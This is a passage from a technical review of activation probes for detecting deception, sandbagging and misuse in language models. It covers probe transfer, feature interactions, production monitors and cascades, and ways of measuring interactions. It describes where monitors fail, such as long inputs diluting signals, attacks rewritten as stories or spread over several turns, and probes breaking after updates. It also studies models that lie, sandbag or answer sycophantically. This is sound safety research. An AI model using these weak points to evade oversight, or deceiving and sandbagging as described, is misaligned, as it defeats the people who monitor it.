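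The interaction between prompt pair and test dataset matters to a developer, but the analysis left it out because the test dataset was not one of its four factors. If prompt pairs had only main effects, the same pair would be best on every dataset, and choosing a separate one for each would gain nothing. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are different kinds of deceptive intent, and that a developer should fit a probe for the kind that matters most. There seem to be fewer kinds than prompts, though. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85.

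### Several directions amount to an interaction

If deception has different directions in different kinds of data, then deception interacts with the kind of data. Let a be +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest reply, and let b be −1 for the first kind of data and +1 for the second. Suppose that the activation contains a·u in the first kind and a·v in the second, where u and v are vectors of length 1. Both cases fit a single formula:

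a(u + v)/2 + ab(v − u)/2

The first term is the main effect of lying, and the second is its interaction with the kind of data. If c is the cosine of the angle between u and v, the interaction accounts for (1 − c)/2 of the variance in this formula. A difference-of-means probe fitted on the first kind of data has a margin of 1 on that kind and c on the second. A probe fitted equally on both kinds has a margin of √((1 + c)/2) on each.

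| Cosine, c | Interaction's share | Margin on the second kind, fitted on the first | Margin on each kind, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 75% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 100% | −1 | 0 |

A large interaction can therefore stop a probe fitted on one kind of data from working on the other, even when a single linear probe could work well on both. A probe fitted on both kinds fails completely only if the two directions are exactly opposite, though its margin may be too small to be useful when they are nearly opposite.

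Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured such a cosine in Llama-3.1-70B. One set of prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. The other set gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction, and a second language model judged whether it had deceived. The cosine between the directions from the two sets was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. If the two vectors were equally long, the interaction would account for 24% and 28% of the variance, by the formula above.

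A cosine of that size should allow fairly good transfer, and it did. Probes fitted on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, and the best probe fitted on instructed deception had 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works on obvious lies. A simpler explanation may be that instructed lies move the activations further, which makes them easier for any probe to separate. This fits the results for probes tested on the same kind of deception they were fitted on, which had an AUROC of 1.000 for instructed deception and 0.981 for spontaneous deception. The two transfer scores also come from different set-ups, because the best instructed probe was fitted on activations from the end of the prompt and tested on activations from the reply.

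Transfer was much worse when the probe had to classify the type of deception. When fitted on instructed examples, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous set but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. When fitted on spontaneous examples and tested on instructed ones, it correctly classified at least 92% of every class. A developer with only instructed examples could therefore have a probe that detects deception in general reasonably well but identifies fabrication very poorly.

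Counting directions is a less reliable way to measure how varied deception is. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another, and repeated this until the probes stopped working. They found 20 directions in a Qwen model with three billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger ones. But any cue that correlates with deception in a dataset can add a direction, so the directions may not all be separate signals of deception.

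### Rankings that reverse

A probe with a negative margin ranks the new cases backwards. Negated sentences provide the clearest example. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on plain factual statements separate true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions of those statements, the same probes have an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10.

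An XOR would explain this, as with the statements about cities in the LLaMA-2-13B experiments. The early layers probably represent whether the underlying fact holds but have not yet combined that with the negation. In the middle layers, probes of the same form fitted on the same plain statements also work on negated ones, so the improvement must come from what the model has computed by then.

A reversal on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to interpret. A researcher took the datasets of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and fitted linear probes on five smaller models, with one to nine billion parameters. Probes fitted on role-playing replies had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84.

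The researcher tested every transfer between three datasets on each model, for a total of 30 transfers. The mean AUROC was 0.468, which looks like random guessing, but the mean includes those five strongly reversed results.

One reason not to treat the sandbagging result as evidence of an XOR is that the small models processed replies written by Llama-3.3-70B. Their activations therefore show how a model represents another model's deception.

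The question's source also nearly determined the label. In the same researcher's follow-up post, *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different…*, a score based only on which question set an example came from has an AUROC of 0.946. Most of the deceptive answers were to questions about hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones were to general-knowledge questions. If a role-playing probe happened to score general-knowledge questions higher, it would rank honest answers above deceptive ones in the sandbagging data, even without any feature interaction.

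The choice of tokens also mattered a lot. The follow-up used a three-billion-parameter Llama model and fitted one probe on the average of the whole reply and another on the average of its last four tokens. The researcher then replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original replies | AUROC on fixed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
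| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

When only the last four tokens were used, the original replies no longer produced a reversal. The fixed sentence improved one probe and made the other worse, so format differences affect the result, but removing the formatting tags alone did not correct the result. The fixed sentence also removes the model's reasoning, so it is hard to say what changed.

### The part of a probe that transfers

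Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, did not find a reversal on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same models. Their role-playing probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 for the other researcher's. They used layer 15 of 32, while the other researcher used a layer just over a quarter of the way through the model, and they scaled the activations differently. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the layer explains the different results, though using a later layer also corrected the reversal on negated sentences.

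Yoo and Skapars tested whether a probe fitted only on role-playing data could do better than 0.606. They found the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most (the top principal components) and searched for a small set of them that transferred well. The search used labelled examples from the new dataset to choose the components, but the probe's weights still came from role-playing data alone. The selected sets had 8 to 15 components on average.

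| Components available to the role-playing probe | AUROC on insider-trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model without those labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |

A linear probe fitted directly on sandbagging data reached 0.869, so choosing the right components closed most of the gap. The role-playing probe had failed because its weights also depended on features specific to the role-playing data. Yoo and Skapars confirmed this by keeping only the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily, which did not improve its transfer.

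The first search gives an upper limit, because a developer would not have the labels it used. For the last row of the table, a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and rated how likely the contrast was to matter on other kinds of data. This worked well for insider trading but recovered only a quarter of the possible gain on sandbagging.

### Changing only the style

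In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) used Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to test four explanations for why deception probes fail. The first is that deception is a single direction, so a probe fitted on one kind of deception should work on the others. The second is that deception occupies several dimensions. The third is that deceptive activations form a cone, meaning they are sums of several directions with positive weights. The fourth is that the probes measure the model's uncertainty about its next token instead of deception.

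The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on plain factual questions. Kumar then had the models answer in eight other styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic.

| Data used for fitting | Data used for testing | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | All eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Plain style and four new styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

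The repaired probes were still linear and were fitted without examples of the test styles, so using a weighted sum did not cause the original failure. The activations must contain a signal that stays much the same across styles, but fitting on the original data did not favor it over signals that vary more with style. These could be simple cues or stored interactions between deception and style. Varying the style during fitting would help in either case.

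Kumar rejected the uncertainty explanation because removing the effect of uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The case against a single direction is weaker. It rests partly on the finding that a classifier using only the first principal component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while one using five components exceeded 0.90 on every model. But a linear classifier on five components still computes one weighted sum of the activation, which is a single direction. The result therefore shows that the direction of greatest variation is not the best deception detector, but not that detection needs more than one direction. It also does not test interactions, because the classifiers included no products of components.

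The probes' failure to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence against a universal deception direction. Refitting the probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind did not improve transfer in the 12B and 27B models, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failures.

It is also doubtful that the original probes detected lies. Kumar found that in 29 to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. A perfect lie detector could not separate those replies from honest ones, so its AUROC on these labels would be at most about 0.86. The probes scored 0.998, which suggests they detected the instruction to lie.

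### A probe that transferred well

Probes can transfer well, as McKenzie and colleagues found with probes for high-stakes conversations. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples in four languages, four lengths, four tones and four formats, so that none of these properties would correlate with the label. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label with confidence. Probes fitted on one language, length, tone or format were about as accurate on the others.

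The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six quite different datasets, including medical notes, requests to use software tools and messages about mental health. McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples of the target kind raised this to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the AUROC of any language model they tested as a monitor. The higher figures cover only the four datasets that had spare examples for fitting. Still, a few dozen relevant examples seem to help a lot. On FIBS, by contrast, adding more than 100,000 general conversations raised AUROC by less than 0.03 in all but one of 12 comparisons.

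High stakes are easier to detect than deception. They are usually visible in the text, and GPT-4o assigned the labels from the text alone. McKenzie and colleagues also dropped ambiguous cases from both the fitting and the test data. A medical emergency raises the stakes whatever the user's tone, so a probe that captures only main effects may be enough for most conversations.

The probe's mistakes suggest that it can fail when the meaning of one word depends on the words around it. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its rating when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". It also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". The researchers wrote these prompts to mislead the probe, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

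### Telling the explanations apart

An AUROC far below 0.5 can have several causes, and it does not mean that the information is gone. An unstored XOR would reverse the ranking, and so would a cue that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. A score near 0.5 is even less specific. The directions may be perpendicular, an irrelevant feature may obscure the signal, or an average may combine correct and reversed rankings. The information may also be missing, but this cannot be determined from the score alone.

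Fitting a linear probe on both kinds of data tells more.

| Explanation | AUROC on the new kind | Linear probe fitted on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The probe used a cue specific to its fitting data | Anything from 0 to 1 | Works |
| Deception has different directions in the two kinds | High, near 0.5 or low, depending on the cosine | Works unless the directions are nearly opposite |
| The fitting data had only one style | Often near 0.5 | Works, even on further styles |
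| The label is an XOR that the activations do not store | Near 0 | Fails |

The probe itself needs an interaction term only in the last case. The linear probes of Natarajan and colleagues, Kumar, and Yoo and Skapars all worked much better when fitted on data of the new kind or from a wider range of styles. This is evidence against an unstored XOR in those tests. But a refitted probe can also pick up a new cue. In the sandbagging data, for example, the source of the question almost gives away the label.

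Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the best test between these explanations in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They fitted a separate linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five types of true and false statements, about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four types. They then built a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects false statements in this setting, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie.

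This definition of lying is unusual, but it makes the label an exact XOR of whether the statement is false and whether the user expects falsehoods. The probes fitted on ordinary statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on this dataset and on one of sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe fitted on the inverted dataset tended to rank ordinary statements backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

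Natarajan and colleagues may have observed the same effect. Their original probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on a dataset in which the model was pressured to lie about facts it knew. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

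Long, Fu and colleagues, in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, similarly found that linear probes could predict whether a model would answer true or false under instruction. As in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, a probe can track the answer the situation calls for rather than the truth.

Ying and colleagues then fitted one linear probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe fitted on that dataset alone. No weighted sum of falsehood and expectation could match that performance, so the activations must already contain some other combination of the two. The separate probes failed because their fitting data never varied the user's expectation.

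Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked in only one domain. They isolated these by first removing the directions that worked in every domain. The remaining probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. A probe fitted on one domain therefore learns a mixture of general and domain-specific directions.

A version of the cosine between two probes that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary a lot predicted how well a probe would transfer. It explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes this result less surprising. Calculating it requires a probe fitted on the new domain, so a developer who has no labelled examples from that domain cannot use it to anticipate poor transfer.

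Further training of the model can change these relationships. Probes fitted on the four types of statement other than ethical ones had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A monitor fitted before the last stage of training may therefore transfer less well afterwards.

Ying and colleagues tested only linear probes, but a second-order probe fitted on the ordinary statements would probably have failed in the same way, because the user's expectation is constant in those data.

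## Probes in production monitoring

A monitor for live traffic may have to handle inputs hundreds of times longer than the examples it was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how several standard probe designs failed on such inputs at Google DeepMind. The paper's probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. They do not monitor the model's answers.

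Cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmless requests can look almost the same as harmful ones. For example, a student might ask how a famous breach worked. Kramár and colleagues fitted the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. They then tested the probes on prompts that place a short request among whole code repositories. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

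### Why long inputs defeat some probes

The table compares some of the designs. A probe's heads are its separate sets of weights.

| Monitor | Score at each token | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | Weighted sum | Average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, running average | Weighted sum | Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
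| Attention | Small neural network | Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also fitted on long prompts | Small neural network | Attention-weighted average | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | Small neural network | Highest score for each head, added up | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Windowed attention | Small neural network | Highest attention-weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
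| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | None | None | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

Averaging token scores fails because a long input dilutes the signal. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. On its own, the request averages 4. Inside a 900,000-token prompt that is otherwise ordinary code, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for code alone.

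An attention probe can avoid this if it gives the harmful tokens enough weight. Each token's weight is proportional to e^q, where q is a second score computed from its activation. For 100 harmful tokens to get half of the total weight, their q must exceed that of the other tokens by about 2.2 in a 1,000-token prompt and 9.1 in a 900,000-token one. Training on short prompts puts little pressure on the probe to learn such a large gap. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the plain attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts their statement at one point that attention triggers too often on long inputs.

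Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data fixed the problem without changing the probe's design, so the data had caused the failure. But adding them made training 22 times as expensive.

Taking the highest score avoids dilution but gives a long input more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token in a harmless prompt independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the monitor flags 0.01% of 1,000-token prompts and 8.6% of 900,000-token prompts. The first two rows of the table show this trade-off most clearly, because both probes use a linear token score fitted in the same way. Switching from the average to the highest running average reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7% but raised the false alarm rate on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%.

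The windowed attention probe averages within 10-token windows, a compromise between averaging over the whole prompt and relying on a single token. A short request can fill a window, so the rest of the prompt cannot dilute it, and the averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments, although another design, found by automated search, did about equally well.

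The comparison probably makes linear probes look worse than they are. On a set of public classification tasks, the linear probe from the same training code had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.95 and the attention probe 0.98. Kramár and colleagues attribute the weak result to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Better settings might narrow the gap on short prompts, but they would not prevent dilution.

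Google has since deployed probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this work, but they do not say which probe design Google deployed. Probes alone still miss many attacks. The windowed attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

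### How pooling models interactions between tokens

With maximum pooling, the effect of one token's score depends on the scores of the other tokens. Raising a score from 0 to 1 raises the maximum by 1 if every other score is 0, but leaves it unchanged if another score is already 1. Maximum pooling therefore contains interactions between positions even when the score at each token is linear. Averaging doesn't add such interactions, because a given change in one score changes the average by the same amount whatever the other scores are.

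A max-pooled probe can therefore distinguish the two texts in the earlier averaging example. Features a and b occur at the same token in text A and at different tokens in text B. With the linear score a + b, the two tokens score 2 and 0 in text A, and 1 and 1 in text B. Both texts average 1, but the maximum is 2 in text A and 1 in text B.

A single maximum can't detect an XOR of features at two tokens. Its alarm goes off when any token's score exceeds the threshold, so a token that triggers the alarm in one combination also triggers it when the other token changes. Subtracting the minimum fixes this. If the first token scores a and the second scores b, then:

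| a | b | Maximum | Minimum | Maximum − minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the XOR. The best probe from Google DeepMind's automated search uses both quantities needed for this calculation, the maximum and the minimum over tokens. The search reached this design after about 2,500 attempts using AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. Using both quantities doesn't show that the probe detects XORs, and its token scores are nonlinear anyway.

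Attention also creates interactions, because a token's share of the weight depends on every other token. It can detect an XOR of two features at the same token. Suppose this token has the score s = a + b and the weight e^(−2s), and one other token has a score of 0 and a weight of 1. The weighted average of the scores is 0 when neither feature is present, 0.12 when one is, and 0.04 when both are. A threshold of 0.08 therefore detects the XOR, although both s and the exponent are linear in the activation.

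*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, from Reflection AI, compares six probe designs on long records of AI agents at work. All six use a small neural network at each token, so none is a plain linear probe. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records, a recurrent probe, which combines tokens by keeping a running summary of earlier ones, found 93.1% of harmful passages. A probe that scored each token separately found 83.3%. Part of the difference arose because the recurrent probe flagged more passages overall, including 10.8% of harmless ones, compared with 8.7% for the probe that scored tokens separately.

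The two probes caught nearly the same share of harmful records, 94.1% and 92.7%. One alarm is enough to flag a record, so a probe can miss several harmful passages and still flag the record. Combining tokens mainly helped to locate the harm, which matters if the monitor has to interrupt an agent at the right moment. With 10,000 labelled passages, the two probes performed about equally well, and the recurrent probe did better only as the data grew towards a million.

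### A linear probe as the first stage

Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that still uses a linear score at each token. Its probe uses activations from every layer. Using fewer layers made it less effective, perhaps because the model stores different combinations of features at different depths.

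The probe has to produce a score while the model is still writing, but the labels cover whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one becomes harmful later, ordinary fitting pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by e raised to the token's current score. Tokens that score low then count for very little, and a confident false alarm incurs a heavy penalty.

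They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token can't cause an alarm. In use, they replace this with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number. Each change made the probe harder to evade, and combining them worked best.

If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Including the probe's score helps because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers.

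Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of the system. Hired testers looked for serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
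| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The new system clearly uses much less compute. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system, but higher than the rates of the two systems just before the new one. The evidence for better security is also thin. If the new system were as vulnerable as its predecessor, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time.

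Google DeepMind's cascade works like the polynomial cascade described earlier, except that uncertain cases go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its error was lower than that of either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything. Kramár and colleagues put the share sent to Flash at 8% in their main text and about 3% in an appendix.

These systems mostly detect misuse by people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitor for the company's own models, which is closer to the aim of detecting unsafe cognition. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people who respond.

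### What a second stage adds

The reason for these layers is that unsafe cases are rare. If a share π of conversations is unsafe, and a monitor has recall R and false-positive rate F, the share of its alarms that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the earlier example, one conversation in 10,000 is unsafe, and the probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. About 0.94% of the conversations it flags are unsafe. Perfect recall would raise that share to only 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% with recall still at 95% would raise it to 8.7%.

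The table compares slightly improving the probe with adding a second stage, for a million conversations of which 100 are unsafe. The improved probe has 97% recall and a 0.7% false-positive rate, which is a plausible gain from adding interaction terms. The second stage confirms 95% of the real alarms it receives and 1% of the false ones.

| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
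|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Improved probe | 97 | 6,999 | 1.4% |
| Linear probe and second stage | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Improved probe and second stage | 92 | 70 | 57% |

Adding a second stage reduces false alarms far more than improving the probe does, and the second stage has to process only about 1% of conversations. This is why McKenzie and colleagues saw probes as a first filter. The benefit would be smaller if the second stage wrongly flagged the same harmless conversations as the probe.

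A second stage cannot catch unsafe conversations that the first stage never sends to it. The right fix depends on how the linear probe scores them. If the five it misses score just below the threshold, the developer can lower the threshold slightly and escalate, say, 2% of traffic instead of 1%. But if they are XOR cases that score about the same as a typical safe conversation, a threshold low enough to catch them would escalate about half of all traffic. A second-order probe that ranks them correctly would then be worth having.

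The extra computation is rarely a reason to avoid interaction terms. At two operations per parameter, the fifth-order probe for Gemma needs roughly 2.8 million operations to produce a score. Even if it ran at every token, it would use no more compute than sending an extra 0.02% of traffic to a text monitor with eight billion parameters. The bigger obstacle is finding enough labelled examples of the unsafe combinations.

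Running any probe on live traffic also adds overhead that a count of operations leaves out. When Reflection AI's probe shared a graphics processor with the main model, the system produced up to 8% fewer tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on a separate processor reduced the loss to 0.6%.

### Unsafe cases that nobody noticed

Anthropic measured its refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without affecting users. From December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. If one query in 10,000 was dangerous, at most a fifth of the system's flags could have been correct. The actual share of correct flags and the number of dangerous queries missed are both unknown.

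Developers can check a random sample of unflagged conversations for unsafe ones, but the sample has to be very large. Together, the linear probe and second stage in the table miss 10 unsafe conversations in a million. A developer would have to review about 300,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A reviewer who wrongly marks 0.1% of safe conversations as unsafe would also produce about 300 false positives in that sample.

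Developers estimate recall on cases they already know to be unsafe, which may be easier to detect. Reflection AI's recurrent probe, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless validation records, caught 92.1% of harmful records from the company's own simulated attacks but only 72.7% of those from deployment data.

Labelling errors can also hide the probe's misses. Reflection AI used a language model to label passages and excluded those it labelled inconsistently, so the test leaves out these ambiguous cases. Staff reviewed passages from harmful records that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. They found these errors because the probe had flagged the passages. If the labelling model and the probe both miss the same kind of harm, the test counts the probe's miss as a correct decision.

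A probe that has worked well in production may still fail when the model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model represents its features, and that earlier studies had not systematically tested whether probes remain reliable after routine updates. A probe that stops working after an update may raise fewer alarms, which operators could mistake for safer traffic.

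## How to test for interactions a monitor misses

A developer has to test directly for dangerous combinations of features that a monitor misses, because the number of alarms it raises doesn't show whether it misses any. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so it has no interactions between activation coordinates to measure. The developer can instead fit a more flexible classifier on the same examples and measure the interactions it has learned, search for combinations of words or internal features that change what the model does, or build a test set that contains every combination of the features that matter.

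### Measuring interactions in a fitted classifier

Suppose a developer projects activations onto a few named directions, such as one for false claims and one for denials, and trains a small neural network to predict lies from the projections. The H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), is the best-known measure of interactions in such a classifier.

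It uses partial dependence. To get the partial dependence on input j at a value v, set that input to v in every example, leave the other inputs alone, and average the classifier's outputs. Setting two inputs at once gives their joint partial dependence. After shifting each function so that it averages zero, sum over the examples:

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − Fⱼ(xⱼ) − Fₖ(xₖ)]² / Σ Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)²

H² is the share of two features' joint effect that their separate effects don't explain. If the features are balanced and independent, H² is 1/3 for AND and 1 for XOR.

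With N examples, each partial dependence function takes up to N² model evaluations, so testing a pair of features takes about 3N². For 1,000 examples, that is three million evaluations, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a language model. Using fewer examples makes the estimate unstable, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out. There is also no agreed value of H at which an interaction counts as strong, and H can exceed 1.

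Correlated features are the main reason to distrust a high H. For the XOR of two features that are each true in 10% of examples, H² is 0.22 if the features are independent and 5.0 if they agree in 96% of examples. The value rises because partial dependence averages over combinations that rarely occur, which produces large main effects that don't match the real examples. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) also warns that correlated features can inflate H.

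H can also be high for variables that don't interact. In a test in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), it missed the two variables that did interact and was highest for pairs of variables that had no effect. This is probably because H divides by the size of the pair's joint effect. If neither variable matters, that effect is close to zero, and a little noise can make up most of it. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole function instead when only influential interactions are of interest.

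Since a flexible classifier also fits noise, H is rarely zero even without an interaction. To find out how large H gets by chance, a developer can fit a classifier that has no interactions, draw new labels from its predicted probabilities, refit the flexible classifier on those labels and recompute H, repeating the last three steps several times. Friedman and Popescu used ten repetitions of a similar procedure on artificial data with 100 variables to separate the five variables that interacted from the three that had only main effects.

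### The gap between Sobol' indices

Subtracting an input's first-order Sobol' index from its total index gives the share of output variance that comes from interactions involving that input. In the Ishigami function, this gap is 24 percentage points for x₁ and x₃ and zero for x₂. A positive gap means that the input interacts with at least one other input, but in general it doesn't identify which ones.

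To estimate a total index, replace one input in an example with its value from another example and record how much the output changes. The index is

Tᵢ = E[(change in output)²] / (2 × variance of the output)

Hahn and colleagues estimate that doing this for d inputs takes about d(N + 2) evaluations, where N is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that is about 10,000 evaluations for ten named features and 8.2 million for the 8,192 coordinates of a Llama-3.3-70B activation. Computing first-order indices takes additional evaluations.

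The gap is not a reliable measure of interaction when inputs are correlated. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, learning x₁ removes 90% of the variance of x₁ + x₂, because x₁ also predicts x₂. Once x₂ is known, learning x₁ removes only the remaining 10%. The gap is therefore −80 percentage points even though the function has no interactions, and a negative gap like this could easily hide a real interaction.

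Hahn and colleagues work around this by rewriting the inputs as principal components, which are uncorrelated, and adding a layer that converts the components back to the original inputs before they enter the network. The components can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. A developer also learns little about truth or denial from an interaction between the third and eighth components.

### Shapley interaction indices and second derivatives

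Shapley interaction indices come from game theory and treat inputs as players who are either present or absent. Let f(S) be the output when only the inputs in S are present and neutral values replace the rest. For inputs i and j out of n, the index is a weighted average over all groups S of the other inputs:

I(i, j) = Σ w(S) [f(S and i and j) − f(S and i) − f(S and j) + f(S)]

where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, which gives each group size the same total weight.

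Calculating these indices exactly for n inputs takes 2ⁿ evaluations, or about a million for 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives about 20 inputs as the limit of existing software.

An interaction that changes sign can cancel out in the average. In an XOR of three features, the bracket for a and b is −2 when c is absent and +2 when c is present, so the index for a and b is zero. The same is true of the other two pairs, so only the index for all three features shows the interaction. Variants such as the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shapley indices divide the credit for larger groups differently, so they can give the same pair different values.

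Hessian-based scores use the second derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the effect of one input changes as the other increases. They need no masking, and automatic differentiation can produce a row of the Hessian with the computation needed for a few ordinary gradients. But the full Hessian for 8,192 coordinates has about 33.6 million distinct entries per example, and each entry describes F only very close to that example.

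Tests that rely on second derivatives at a point work poorly on piecewise linear networks. For example, the function max(0, a + b − 1) computes the AND of two binary features, but its second derivatives are zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1) because it is flat around the first point and has a constant slope around the second. A method that compares outputs at distant points would find the interaction.

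Second derivatives can also find interactions in a linear probe if the developer differentiates its probability p instead of its score:

∂²p/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = wᵢwⱼ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

This is zero at p = 0.5 and usually nonzero elsewhere. The interaction comes entirely from converting the score to a probability. For the same reason, *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* computes H for yes-or-no classifiers on the logit scale, the log of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

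### Searching for combinations of words

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX for inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. It masks different sets of words, records how the model's output changes, and fits the formula

f(m) = Σ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

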